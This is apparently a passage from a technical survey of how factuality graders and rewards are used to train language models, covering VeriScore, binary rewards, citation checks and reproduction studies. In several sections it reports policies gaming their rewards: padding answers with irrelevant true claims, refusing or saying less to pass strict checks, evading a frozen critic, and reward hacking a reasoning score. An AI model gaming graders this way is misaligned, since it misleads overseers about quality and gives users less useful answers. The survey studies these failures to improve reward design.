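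Careful human work leaves some errors too. For SimpleQA, two people answered each question independently, and Wei and colleagues kept only the questions on which they agreed. A third person then answered 1,000 of these questions, and the grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues examined each rejection:

- 15 were right answers that the grader had misjudged.
- 28 revealed a problem with the question or its reference answer, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that disagreed.
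- 13 were the third person's own mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question asked for the month as well.

The grader and the key each failed on fewer than 3% of the questions, but together they caused more than three quarters of the rejections because the person was nearly always right. Similarly, as a policy improved during training and made fewer real mistakes, errors by the grader or the key would account for a growing share of the remaining rejections.

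Choosing hard questions can raise the share of faulty ones. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of 1,218 SimpleQA questions, about 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. That is much higher than Wei and colleagues' estimate of 3%, but the 1,218 questions were not a random sample, because Haas and colleagues had favoured questions that three leading models all answered incorrectly. A good model will appear to fail if the reference answer is wrong, so this kind of selection tends to collect faulty questions. Developers who choose training questions for their low pass rates run the same risk.

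Reference answers can also become outdated, as OpenAI found with its list of a well-known person's children. The SimpleQA question writers tried to prevent this by making their questions more specific. A question about a television character's partner, for example, had to name the season. Ko and colleagues allowed a question about the 2023 world championship of a video game, but not one about the current champion. This works for a fixed test, but a model also has to answer questions about the present, and a training set that includes such questions needs regular updates.

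### How often people agree with these graders

Wei and colleagues read 300 of the SimpleQA grader's verdicts, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with two. They describe this as an informal check. Agreement is usually lower on more complicated material.

In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, the grader's verdicts matched human judgments on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The grader rejected 15% of the answers that people considered right, but accepted only about 3% of those they considered wrong. Some of the rejected answers were consistent with the facts but lacked detail.

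When a grader disagrees with experts, the cause may be that the experts disagree among themselves. *QuArch* (2025) compared a Claude model with experts on 925 answers about computer architecture. The model matched the experts' consensus 89.41% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 90.92% of the time, so the grader had little room to do better by this measure.

Partial credit is harder to grade consistently. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) graded 330 answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect. Under a strict count, a small Llama model agreed with a human annotator 50.0% of the time when it did not see the question and 54.2% when it did, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed 68.7% of the time. Under a looser count that also credited "incomplete", agreement was between 82% and 85% in all three cases.

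The choice of grader can matter even when the marking rules stay the same. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*, Knight, Serpedin and Kurban (2026) tested a model's answers to questions about old conversations. The model first graded its own answers, and it passed four that explicitly failed to answer the question. The researchers then re-graded the answers with a newer OpenAI model. This changed 94 definite grades, 84 of them from incorrect to correct, so the first grader had mostly been too harsh. In a random sample, the settled judgements of two people agreed with the new grades in 92.9% of definite comparisons (kappa 0.805).

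In *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, the grader was 92.67% accurate on 300 answers that people labelled. Those people could see the same reference answers as the grader, as could the people who checked the legal answers. Their agreement with the grader is good evidence that it can compare an answer with a reference answer, but it would not reveal an error in the reference answer.

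## Grading a long answer claim by claim against retrieved evidence

A long answer, such as a biography, can contain dozens of statements, some true and some false. Grading the whole answer as right or wrong would give an answer with one mistake the same grade as an answer with twenty. The usual solution, which SAFE also uses, is to check each claim separately and count how many the evidence supports.

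### From an answer to a score

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) developed this approach for biographies. They split each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and measured its precision, the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because about 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. Human checking cost about $4 per biography. An automated version estimated a model's overall score with an error below 2%. Mistakes on individual facts can cancel out in that average, so the low error doesn't show that the scores of separate answers, which training uses, are accurate.

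*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) introduced FactTune, a training method based on FActScore. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and FActScore is used to determine which answer in each pair is more precise. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The pairs stay fixed during training, so the grading can happen in advance, whereas GRPO needs new grades at every step. FActScore measures only precision, so a biography that states just one fact scores 100% if that fact is correct.

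Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, adapted the approach to other kinds of text. Their grader, VeriScore, works in four steps.

1. A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence, with a few neighbouring sentences as context, and lists the verifiable claims. Each claim describes a single event or state, with the details needed to identify it. The model replaces pronouns with names and skips advice, opinions and fiction.
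2. A program enters each claim into Google and keeps the title, link and short extract of up to ten results.
3. A language model decides whether these results support the claim. They have to support every part of it.
4. The program counts the claims and calculates the score.

If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, then

precision: P = S / T

recall at K: R = min(S / K, 1)

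F1 at K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims an answer needs for full recall. For each type of question, Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested. If K is 20, an answer with two claims, both supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18. An answer with 25 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.6, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.67.

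Recall at K only roughly measures completeness, because nobody knows how many facts a complete answer should contain. Song and colleagues point out that the metric penalises short, direct answers when other models write long ones with extra information.

VeriScore labels a claim "unsupported" if the search results contradict it or leave it unresolved. When three people labelled 320 claims using the search results, they found 55% supported, fewer than 3% contradicted, and the other 42% or so unresolved. One unresolved claim was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. The search results did not mention such encounters, which is little evidence either way. A policy trained on these verdicts would lose reward for any true claim that a quick search fails to confirm.

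Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors too. One answer stated that a championship victory "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist. That claim has to stay whole, because separate evidence for the victory and the reputation would not show that one led to the other, but longer claims are harder to confirm. Splitting too finely can let an answer earn credit several times for the same information. SAFE, for example, turned a description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place". Annotators who compared SAFE's lists of claims with VeriScore's preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. *VeriFastScore* (2025), an attempt to speed up VeriScore, kept its definition of a claim and added that each claim should be verifiable against a reliable source, such as Wikipedia.

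### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used VeriScore's verdicts as a reward in GRPO. Their formula has three terms:

reward = S / (1 + T) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × W

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. The second rewards detail. The third rewards relevance, where W is 1 if a judge considers the answer better than one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

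The relevance term is there because, in early experiments, a model gave an answer that was nearly useless even though almost every claim in it was true. Asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, first on example answers and then with GRPO. Across six benchmarks, its average precision rose from 45.0% to 68.1%, and the number of supported claims per answer rose by 23%. They also tried different versions of the reward, with GPT-4o comparing each trained model's answers with those of the untrained model:

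| Terms in the reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision, detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision, relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

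Rewarding precision and detail produced the highest precision, but GPT-4o rated those answers lowest. They contained many general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. The researchers chose the model trained for precision and relevance as their main model, so its reward has no separate term for detail.

An example with invented numbers shows how padding can raise the reward. An answer with ten claims, eight of them supported, scores 8/11, or 0.73, on the first term. If the policy adds four true but irrelevant claims, the score rises to 12/15, or 0.80. If the padding makes the answer lose the comparison with the untrained model, the answer also loses the relevance term, which is worth only 0.1. Four extra claims add less than that to the first term, but seven add almost 0.11, enough to make up for the loss. If the answer was going to lose the comparison anyway,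 perhaps because the policy knows little about the subject, every true but irrelevant claim raises the reward.

The evaluation was partly independent of the training because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the original VeriScore models for testing and different ones for the reward. But both versions split and check answers in the same way, and nobody checked the final answers by hand because the researchers considered it too expensive.

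### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, proposed a simpler reward, called the binary retrieval-augmented reward. The reward is 1 if the grader finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The grader, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer in one pass, rather than claim by claim, against eight passages from web pages that the researchers collected before training.

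They trained Qwen3-8B with this binary reward and, for comparison, with a VeriScore reward. On two sets of long-answer questions, the average share of incorrect claims fell from 61.9% to 37.5% with the binary reward and to 40.6% with VeriScore. The rewards differed more in their effect on general quality, as measured by AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests. The score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with VeriScore. However, the description of the VeriScore reward does not mention a relevance term, and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also found that answers became less useful without one.

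The binary reward cut biographies from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, but the number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). The policy had mostly learned to leave out wrong claims. On short questions, where "I don't know" also receives a reward of 1, the share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%.

If the search finds nothing about a claim, the VeriScore reward counts the claim against the answer, but the binary reward does not. Of the claims that Song and colleagues' annotators did not label as supported, about 89% had a part that the search results neither supported nor contradicted. A reward that penalizes only contradictions would not penalize those gaps. Full web pages should settle more claims than short search extracts do, but a policy could still earn the full binary reward for an invented detail too obscure for any retrieved page to cover.

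An all-or-nothing reward also encourages the policy to write less. When the penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the starting model was weak (β = 0.001), one policy learned to give brief, uninformative answers. Raising β to 0.003 prevented this.

The incentive to make fewer claims is even stronger if the grader checks each claim separately and one rejection is enough to fail the answer. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 2% of true claims, independently of one another. An answer with five true claims would pass 90% of the time, but one with 30 true claims would pass only 55% of the time (0.98³⁰). The policy's own mistakes also favor shorter answers. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being true, five claims are all true 59% of the time, but 30 claims are all true only 4% of the time.

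Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models with a reward of this kind. An answer earned 1 only if the reference documents supported every claim, with small deductions for bad formatting and lack of detail. On biography questions, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no wrong claims rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, while the average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 8.0. But a refusal counted as fully correct, and the trained model refused about 30% of these questions, so refusals may explain most of the rise.

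Wang and colleagues tried to restore the lost detail. When they rewarded the policy for making as many claims as the original model, its answers became longer, but accuracy was the lowest of the options they tested. When they rewarded it for beating the original model's answer on information density, it did not add many claims, possibly because the judge marked down the original model's long answers for their errors. They also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims, which made individual claims slightly more accurate but had less effect on the share of fully correct answers. The all-or-nothing design therefore had no clear advantage in their experiments, unlike in those of Chen, Asai and colleagues.

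*Only Say What You Know* compared the VeriScore and binary rewards on several models. The scores are averages of F1 at K over five benchmarks, multiplied by 100:

| Model | Untrained | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Only the Llama model improved much. The measure may partly explain this, since F1 at K can hide a gain in precision when answers become shorter. The researchers also had more reason to tune their own method than the two rewards, which were only baselines. Their method instead uses VeriScore to label each step of the model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then trains the model to write such labels itself and build its answer from the reliable steps. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the score to 69.1, and further training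 with a stronger model as teacher raised it to 70.6.

### An independent reproduction of five methods

In October 2026, Amatya, Setty and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for training models to be factual, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). The methods use different rewards:

- FLAME ranks a model's answers by precision and trains on pairs of them with DPO.
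- FactAlign labels an answer as desirable if its F1 at 100, measured with SAFE, is above the model's own average. It also labels individual sentences.
- FactGRPO is the name that Amatya and colleagues give to the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
- KnowRL is built for short questions. It gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, with further terms for format and for facts in the model's reasoning.
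- FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds that estimate to the prompt, and gives a reward between −2 and 2 that depends on it.

The researchers first tried to reproduce five published results in their original settings, and none reproduced in full. FLAME made answers more factual, but the researchers could not reproduce the claim that it did so without making them less helpful. FactAlign's published model was 2.7 points better than its starting model. The researchers also trained their own version without part of the original data, and it was 2.6 points worse than its own starting model.

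An accuracy score can mislead when it leaves out questions that the model declines to answer, as it does for KnowRL's published model. On 500 SimpleQA questions, the model declined 93%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy on the questions it did answer still rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, close to the gain its developers reported.

Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method and compared the resulting models on the same questions. The table shows the results for biographies and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions that test for common misconceptions. "Relevant precision" is the share of claims that were both supported and relevant.

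| Method | Claims per biography | Supported claims | Precision (%) | Relevant precision (%) | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1 | 28.3 | 41.6 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8 | 29.4 | 42.4 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3 | 28.4 | 43.5 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1 | 23.7 | 40.3 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2 | 30.1 | 23.1 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 17.0 |

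No method was substantially better than the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies averaged only about three words. FactGRPO had one statistically significant gain, 0.017 in F1 on biographies, measured after the researchers removed irrelevant claims. The gain was no longer significant when they changed K from 20 to 23. Results were similar on a second set of 248 general questions.

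The choice of training algorithm made little difference. Three of the methods grade new answers during training and the other two learn from answers collected beforehand, but neither group performed clearly better. For some methods, the researchers could separately test the first stage, which trains on example answers. In those methods, the later reward-based stage changed precision and F1 by less than three points.

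### Padding with irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. They attribute this to its reward, which was higher on average for biographies with more of these claims. For example, when asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model from one run without a relevance term wrote that it had no information about him and then explained what garden designers do. The precision term gave this answer 0.93 out of 1.

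However, the same study gives reasons to doubt that training caused the padding. The 36% figure was the lowest among the methods that wrote long answers, which ranged up to about 46%. Removing irrelevant claims lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 6.8 points and FactGRPO's by only 4.1, although FactGRPO lost slightly more on the general questions. FactGRPO's average reward also barely rose during training, from 0.704 to 0.718, so the model can't have learned to exploit the reward much.

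The better evidence that this reward encourages padding comes from its designers' full-length training, in which rewarding precision and detail produced more supported claims but made answers less useful. The reproduction confirms that VeriScore gives credit for irrelevant claims and that these claims are common even without special training.

### How far the verdicts depend on the evidence

When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for every method that wrote long answers. With web search, the best and worst of those methods had differed by only seven points. The Wikipedia passages supported two fifths of the claims that the web results supported. FLAME and FactGRPO also moved from below the untrained model to above it. For a developer who used such a grader in training, the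 choice of evidence could therefore matter more than the training method.

When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on each answer, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The choice of K also affected the results. Raising it from 5 to 29 lowered FactGRPO's F1 on the same biographies from 0.464 to 0.347.

Two of the researchers also checked 300 claims by hand, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Both judged that 24 of these were not really claims. Among the claims they labeled the same way, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. Low precision scores therefore probably exaggerate how much a model gets wrong.

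These percentages imply that, on the claims where the annotators agreed, VeriScore rejected about 19% of the supported claims and accepted about 7% of the others. The 19% is far above the 2% in the earlier illustration. If a grader rejected 19% of supported claims independently, an answer with five supported claims would pass an all-or-nothing test only about 35% of the time, and one with 30 would almost never pass. These error rates are rough estimates from about 200 claims, and they leave out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are probably harder.

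The reproduction has important limits:

- All the common comparisons used one model with eight billion parameters and English questions.
- The researchers trained small add-on modules, called adapters, instead of all the model's weights, and trained each method only once.
- FactGRPO had 400 training steps, about 11% of the original number.
- They had to replace some data and models that the original developers had not released.

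The results show that these methods do not reliably work on a small budget, but they do not rule out the much larger gains that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported after full training. Amatya and colleagues did not test the binary reward.

### The cost of checking

Training is shortened partly because checking long answers is expensive. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to grade 400 answers with commercial models, or about $2.60 each. Yue and Vance's three-hour run included 30,720 short answers, and grading that many long ones at the same price would cost about $80,000. Song and colleagues also trained small open models to do the grading, but extracting the claims from 400 answers still took about four hours on one graphics processor.

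Chen, Kulikov and colleagues made VeriScore faster by processing all the sentences and claims of an answer in parallel, which cut the average time per answer from two minutes to less than five seconds. But the grader alone ran on 32 high-end graphics processors, and training and generating the answers took another 40. The binary reward takes less computation because the grader processes each answer only once. Chen, Asai and colleagues report that it handled two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward in the same time.

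Another way to reduce the number of checks is to check only the most doubtful claim. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a second model, the critic, to pick out a claim in each answer that is likely to be wrong. FActScore then checks that claim against Wikipedia. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the policy gets the opposite. A perfect critic would pick a false claim whenever an answer contained one, so no other claim would need checking to tell whether the answer is free of errors.

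They tested RLAC on eight-sentence biographies with Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Precision (%) | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 65.3 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| FactTune | 86.7 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 88.9 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more precise than FactTune with less than a fifth of the checks, although its biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts. The number of checks leaves out the computation needed to train and run the critic. The test covered biographies of only 50 people, and the same tool, FActScore, supplied both the training verdicts and the final scores.

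The method needs reliable verdicts and a critic that keeps learning. When Wu and colleagues replaced the verdicts with random ones, the smaller Qwen3-4B ended up slightly less precise than before training. When they stopped updating the critic, precision reached 82.5%, slightly above the 81.7% with normal training. But the number of correct facts per biography fell from 21.6 to 17.8, because the policy had learned to get around the critic's fixed behavior by saying less.

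## Grading whether citations support what is said

VeriScore and SAFE search for evidence. If the policy has to cite sources, the grader can read the cited pages instead. This narrows the grader's task, but a citation can still be wrong in several ways.

### Four separate checks

- **The source exists.** A program can test whether a web address loads. If the policy may cite only documents it has received, it cannot invent one. References written from memory are much harder to check.
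- **The source is relevant.** It has to deal with the subject of the claim.
- **The source supports the claim.** Its text has to be enough to establish what the policy wrote.
- **The source is right.** A page can support a claim perfectly and be false or out of date.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a citation that passes two of these checks and fails another. A report states that a Taylor series is a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. The page loads and covers Taylor series, but it defines them as infinite sums, so it does not support the claim. If the textbook had misprinted "infinite" as "finite", the citation would have passed every check except the last.

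Graders used in training usually check whether citations support what is said, and sometimes also check relevance. Developers rely on a simple program or the design of the task to ensure that the citations exist, and they mostly assume the sources are accurate.

### Entailment models and prompted graders

One kind of citation grader is a textual entailment model, which estimates whether one text (the premise) establishes another (the hypothesis). The premise is the cited passage, and the hypothesis is the policy's statement. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used an 11-billion-parameter model called TRUE, which returns 1 for entailment and 0 otherwise. Other models give separate probabilities for entailment and contradiction.

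When the cited passages together exceed the entailment model's input limit, as in a case *ALiiCE* (2024) describes, the model can miss part of the evidence.

The alternative is to give a general language model written instructions. To grade support, Leung and colleagues prompted the model to check whether the claim's facts, numbers and dates appear in the source and whether anything contradicts them. The model replies with 1 or 0 and a reason. As with VeriScore, a rejection can mean either that the source contradicts the claim or that it leaves out the information needed to support it.

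Small flaws in a prompt's wording can make the check for relevance overlap with the check for support. With the separate relevance prompt, the grader must also judge whether the page provides "supporting information". When several models used this prompt, their grades differed most often for pages on the right topic that contradicted the claim.

### Citation recall and precision

Gao and colleagues defined two measures of citation quality. **Citation recall** is the share of statements supported by their cited passages taken together. A statement with no citation scores 0. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that count as useful. A citation scores 0 if the statement's citations together fail to support the statement, or if that citation cannot support the statement alone and the others can support it without that citation.

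| Statement | Cited pages | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is Australia's capital and is about 280 km from Sydney by road. | A names the capital, B gives the distance, C describes the Sydney Opera House | 1 | A: 1, B: 1, C: 0 |
| Building began in 1913. | D gives the date | 1 | D: 1 |
| Parliament moved there in 1927. | None | 0 | – |

This answer has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 3/4, for an F1 of about 0.71. Page A cannot support the whole first statement, but it still counts because the other pages do not name the capital.

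If page B gave both facts, however, page A would score 0, although a reader would probably find it a reasonable citation. *ALiiCE* reports a real case like this. Gao and colleagues' automatic verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.1% of recall decisions but only 77.6% of precision decisions.

An answer can have a high citation score without being good. Gao and colleagues found that copying the start of the top search result and citing it earned almost perfect citation scores, so they measured fluency and correctness separately. A training reward based on citations alone would encourage the same copying.

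### GopherCite, an early support model

DeepMind had already trained a model on human judgements of support. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a 280-billion-parameter model that answers a question and quotes a web page as evidence. The software prevents invented quotations by letting the model quote only text that appears in the page.

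GopherCite's raters compared pairs of answers, as WebGPT's did, and also judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. The quotation had to convince them that the whole answer was true. If they knew that the answer was false, they had to mark it unsupported. A reward model learned to predict their preferences and both judgements, and GopherCite was trained on its score.

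Raters found that 80% of GopherCite's answers to a set of factual search questions were both plausible and supported, as were 67% of its answers to questions that needed an explanation. When it used the reward model to choose about a third of the questions to decline, these figures rose to 90% and 80% of the answers it gave.

GopherCite treated any page the search engine returned as reliable. After testing it on questions about common misconceptions, Menick and colleagues concluded that "not all claims supported by evidence are true".

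### Ground-GRPO's reward for citations

Ground-GRPO, which Sim and colleagues published in June 2025, replaces the raters with automatic checks. The policy receives a question and some documents, then writes an answer with numbered citations. Each statement earns points as follows:

| Statement | For the answer | For the citation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a stored answer, with a citation the grader accepts | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
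| Contains a stored answer, with a citation the grader rejects | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Does not contain a stored answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Correct formatting earns up to 2 more points, and an answer in the wrong format gets no credit for its content.

If the grader wrongly rejects a good citation, the penalty cancels the credit for a correct statement, which then scores no higher than a statement that fails to answer the question. Suppose GRPO compares eight one-statement answers, all correct and properly cited, and the grader wrongly rejects one citation. Seven answers score 1 and the other scores 0, giving it an advantage of −2.65, the lowest possible in a group of eight.

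The "Reference Model" in the paper's diagram is three different tools. String matching finds the stored answer, and an entailment model checks the citations. The second stage of training adds questions that the documents cannot answer, and fuzzy matching compares the policy's replies to these questions with a standard refusal.

Sim and colleagues trained two versions of each of three models, one that reasons before answering and one that does not. Their overall score averages three F1 scores, for correct answers, appropriate refusals and citations. Across three datasets, this score rose by an average of 11.5 points for the reasoning versions and 7.0 points for the others.

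Correctness sometimes fell. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several short answers, the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B dropped from 62.5 to 51.3 for correct answers, and its overall score fell too. The researchers also applied Ground-GRPO to models that had already learned from examples of well-cited answers written by GPT-4. The table shows their F1 scores on ASQA before and after:

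| Model | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Citations, before | Citations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 47.2 | 75.8 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 52.4 | 80.7 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 45.0 | 82.8 | 82.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.1 | 49.2 | 85.1 | 89.5 |

Sim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the losses. String matching may have missed correct answers that were worded slightly differently, and the strict reward may have trained the models to give only their one or two highest-confidence answers. On questions that needed longer explanations, the extra training raised the overall score by about 4 points on average.

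The penalty for bad citations also affected when the models refused to answer. Without it, the two models in this test answered nearly every question, although the documents contained answers to only 64% of the questions in one dataset and 21% in another. Qwen3-8B's refusal score on a third dataset fell from 68.0 to 22.8. But removing the penalty slightly improved the overall score of the smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

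### Eight graders compared

Leung and colleagues, at PricewaterhouseCoopers, measured how well general-purpose models grade citations. They generated a long report on 25 topics and planted errors in about 60% of its claims, such as wrong dates, reversed causes and links to unrelated pages. Eight graders then judged the relevance and support of 624 citations, making 1,248 decisions each. Six models voted on every decision to establish the correct verdicts, and a person reviewed all the votes and settled the 378 on which the models disagreed.

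The main measure was F1 for accepted citations:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

| Grader | Relevance F1 | Relevance kappa | Support F1 | Support kappa | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.908 | 0.636 | 0.710 | 0.649 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.888 | 0.542 | 0.671 | 0.580 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.866 | 0.551 | 0.750 | 0.701 | 49 |
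| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.851 | 0.523 | 0.649 | 0.590 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.823 | 0.461 | 0.724 | 0.653 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.819 | 0.463 | 0.670 | 0.615 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.746 | 0.343 | 0.708 | 0.632 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.700 | 0.322 | 0.726 | 0.675 | 30 |

GPT-5-mini was best on relevance and one of the cheapest. The margins of error on support overlap for all eight models, so none is clearly best.

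The two leaders, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had also voted on which verdicts counted as correct, which may have raised their scores. In the 378 cases that a person settled, GPT-5-mini still led on relevance, with an F1 of 0.832. On support, Claude Opus 4.6 fell to 0.672, behind GPT-5.4-mini at 0.780.

The F1 scores for relevance are also less impressive than they look. According to the final verdicts, 79.3% of the sources were relevant, so a grader that accepted every source would have an F1 of 0.885, higher than six of the eight models. Its kappa would be 0, so kappa is the better measure here.

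### Why the direction of error matters

Two graders with similar F1 scores can affect training very differently. The table compares two such graders on judging support and applies Ground-GRPO's citation reward of +0.5 or −0.5. Leung and colleagues give the rejection rates in their text. The acceptance rates are derived from those rejection rates, the F1 scores and the share of citations that were supported (18.4%).

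| | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.671 | 0.649 |
| Supported citations rejected | 18% | 47% |
| Unsupported citations accepted | about 14% | about 2% |
| Average reward for a supported citation | +0.32 | +0.03 |
| Average reward for an unsupported citation | −0.36 | −0.48 |

GPT-OSS-120B rejects so many good citations that a supported one would receive almost no reward on average. If there were no penalty for leaving out the citation, the policy would have little incentive to cite. GPT-5.4-mini would reward good citations much more, but also about one in seven unsupported ones. If those unsupported citations have something in common, such as a particular kind of page, training could make them more frequent. F1 counts both errors equally, so it doesn't show whether a grader discourages citing or encourages bad citations.

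Leung and colleagues did not train a policy, so these effects on training are predictions. Their error rates come from a single report full of planted errors. The graders mostly erred by being too strict. They rejected about 86% of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all claims that stated the opposite of the truth, but most also rejected a substantial share of properly supported claims. Every grader also judged too few sources relevant.

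### Rewarding reasoning that follows the evidence

A policy can find the right evidence and still fail to use it. One model that Sim and colleagues trained concluded in its reasoning that Josef Bican was football's highest scorer, but then replied that it could not find an answer. Other training methods therefore check the reasoning as well as the answer.

Tamo, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenceRL*, trained models to diagnose heart conditions from patient records and to answer bar exam questions. Their reward is

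reward = format + correctness + 2 × grounding

An entailment model scores grounding by comparing the policy's reasoning with each piece of evidence and subtracting the probability of contradiction from the probability of entailment. The reward uses only the score furthest from zero, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If one section of a patient's record gives a score of +0.9 and another gives −0.8, the contradiction has no effect on the reward.

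After training, the F1 score for Llama-3.2-3B's top three diagnoses rose from 37.0 to 54.5, and the share of its diagnoses that were correct and well supported rose from 31.8% to 61.6%. On the bar exam, the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that were correct and well supported rose from 18.8% to 41.0%, while the share that were correct but contradicted the evidence fell from 12.8% to 4.3%. Its accuracy rose only from 57.3% to 60.7%, well within the margin of error.

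Much of the improvement in diagnosis came from rewarding correctness. Adding the grounding reward made the reasoning fit the evidence better but cost 3 to 5 points of F1:

| Model | Diagnosis F1, without grounding reward | Diagnosis F1, with it | Average grounding, without it | Average grounding, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.5 | 54.5 | 56.4 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49.7 | 46.8 | 39.4 | 54.0 |
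| Gemma-3-12B | 54.2 | 49.3 | 25.8 | 38.0 |

The same entailment model supplied both the reward and these grounding scores. When Tamo and colleagues switched to another entailment model, the share of diagnoses that were both correct and supported still rose for all five models they tested, but by at most 16 points, compared with almost 30 before. They think the second entailment model was less sensitive because it lacked medical training. Some of the original gain may also have been specific to the first entailment model. Neither entailment model checks whether the evidence itself is right.

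*Beyond Correctness* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes VERITAS, a method for models that search several times before answering. A grader checks whether the reasoning of the model being trained uses the results of each search and is consistent with them. The grader is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reproduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts on 24,000 examples. On 100 other examples, it agreed with one researcher's labels 91% of the time (kappa 0.819), compared with 85% for Claude.

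A correct final answer earned 1 point, and reasoning that followed the search results earned 0.05. Average accuracy on seven sets of questions rose from 43.1% to 44.7%, and three more runs gave similar results. The score for using the search results rose from 60.8% to 69.7%, although the same grader produced both this score and the reward.

The timing of the reasoning reward also mattered. Xu, Wu and colleagues rewarded only correct answers in the first pass through the training data, then gradually added the reward for reasoning. When they rewarded reasoning from the start, the reasoning score reached 76.6% but accuracy was only 43.3%, which they describe as a form of reward hacking. Larger weights on the reasoning rewards also made the model worse.

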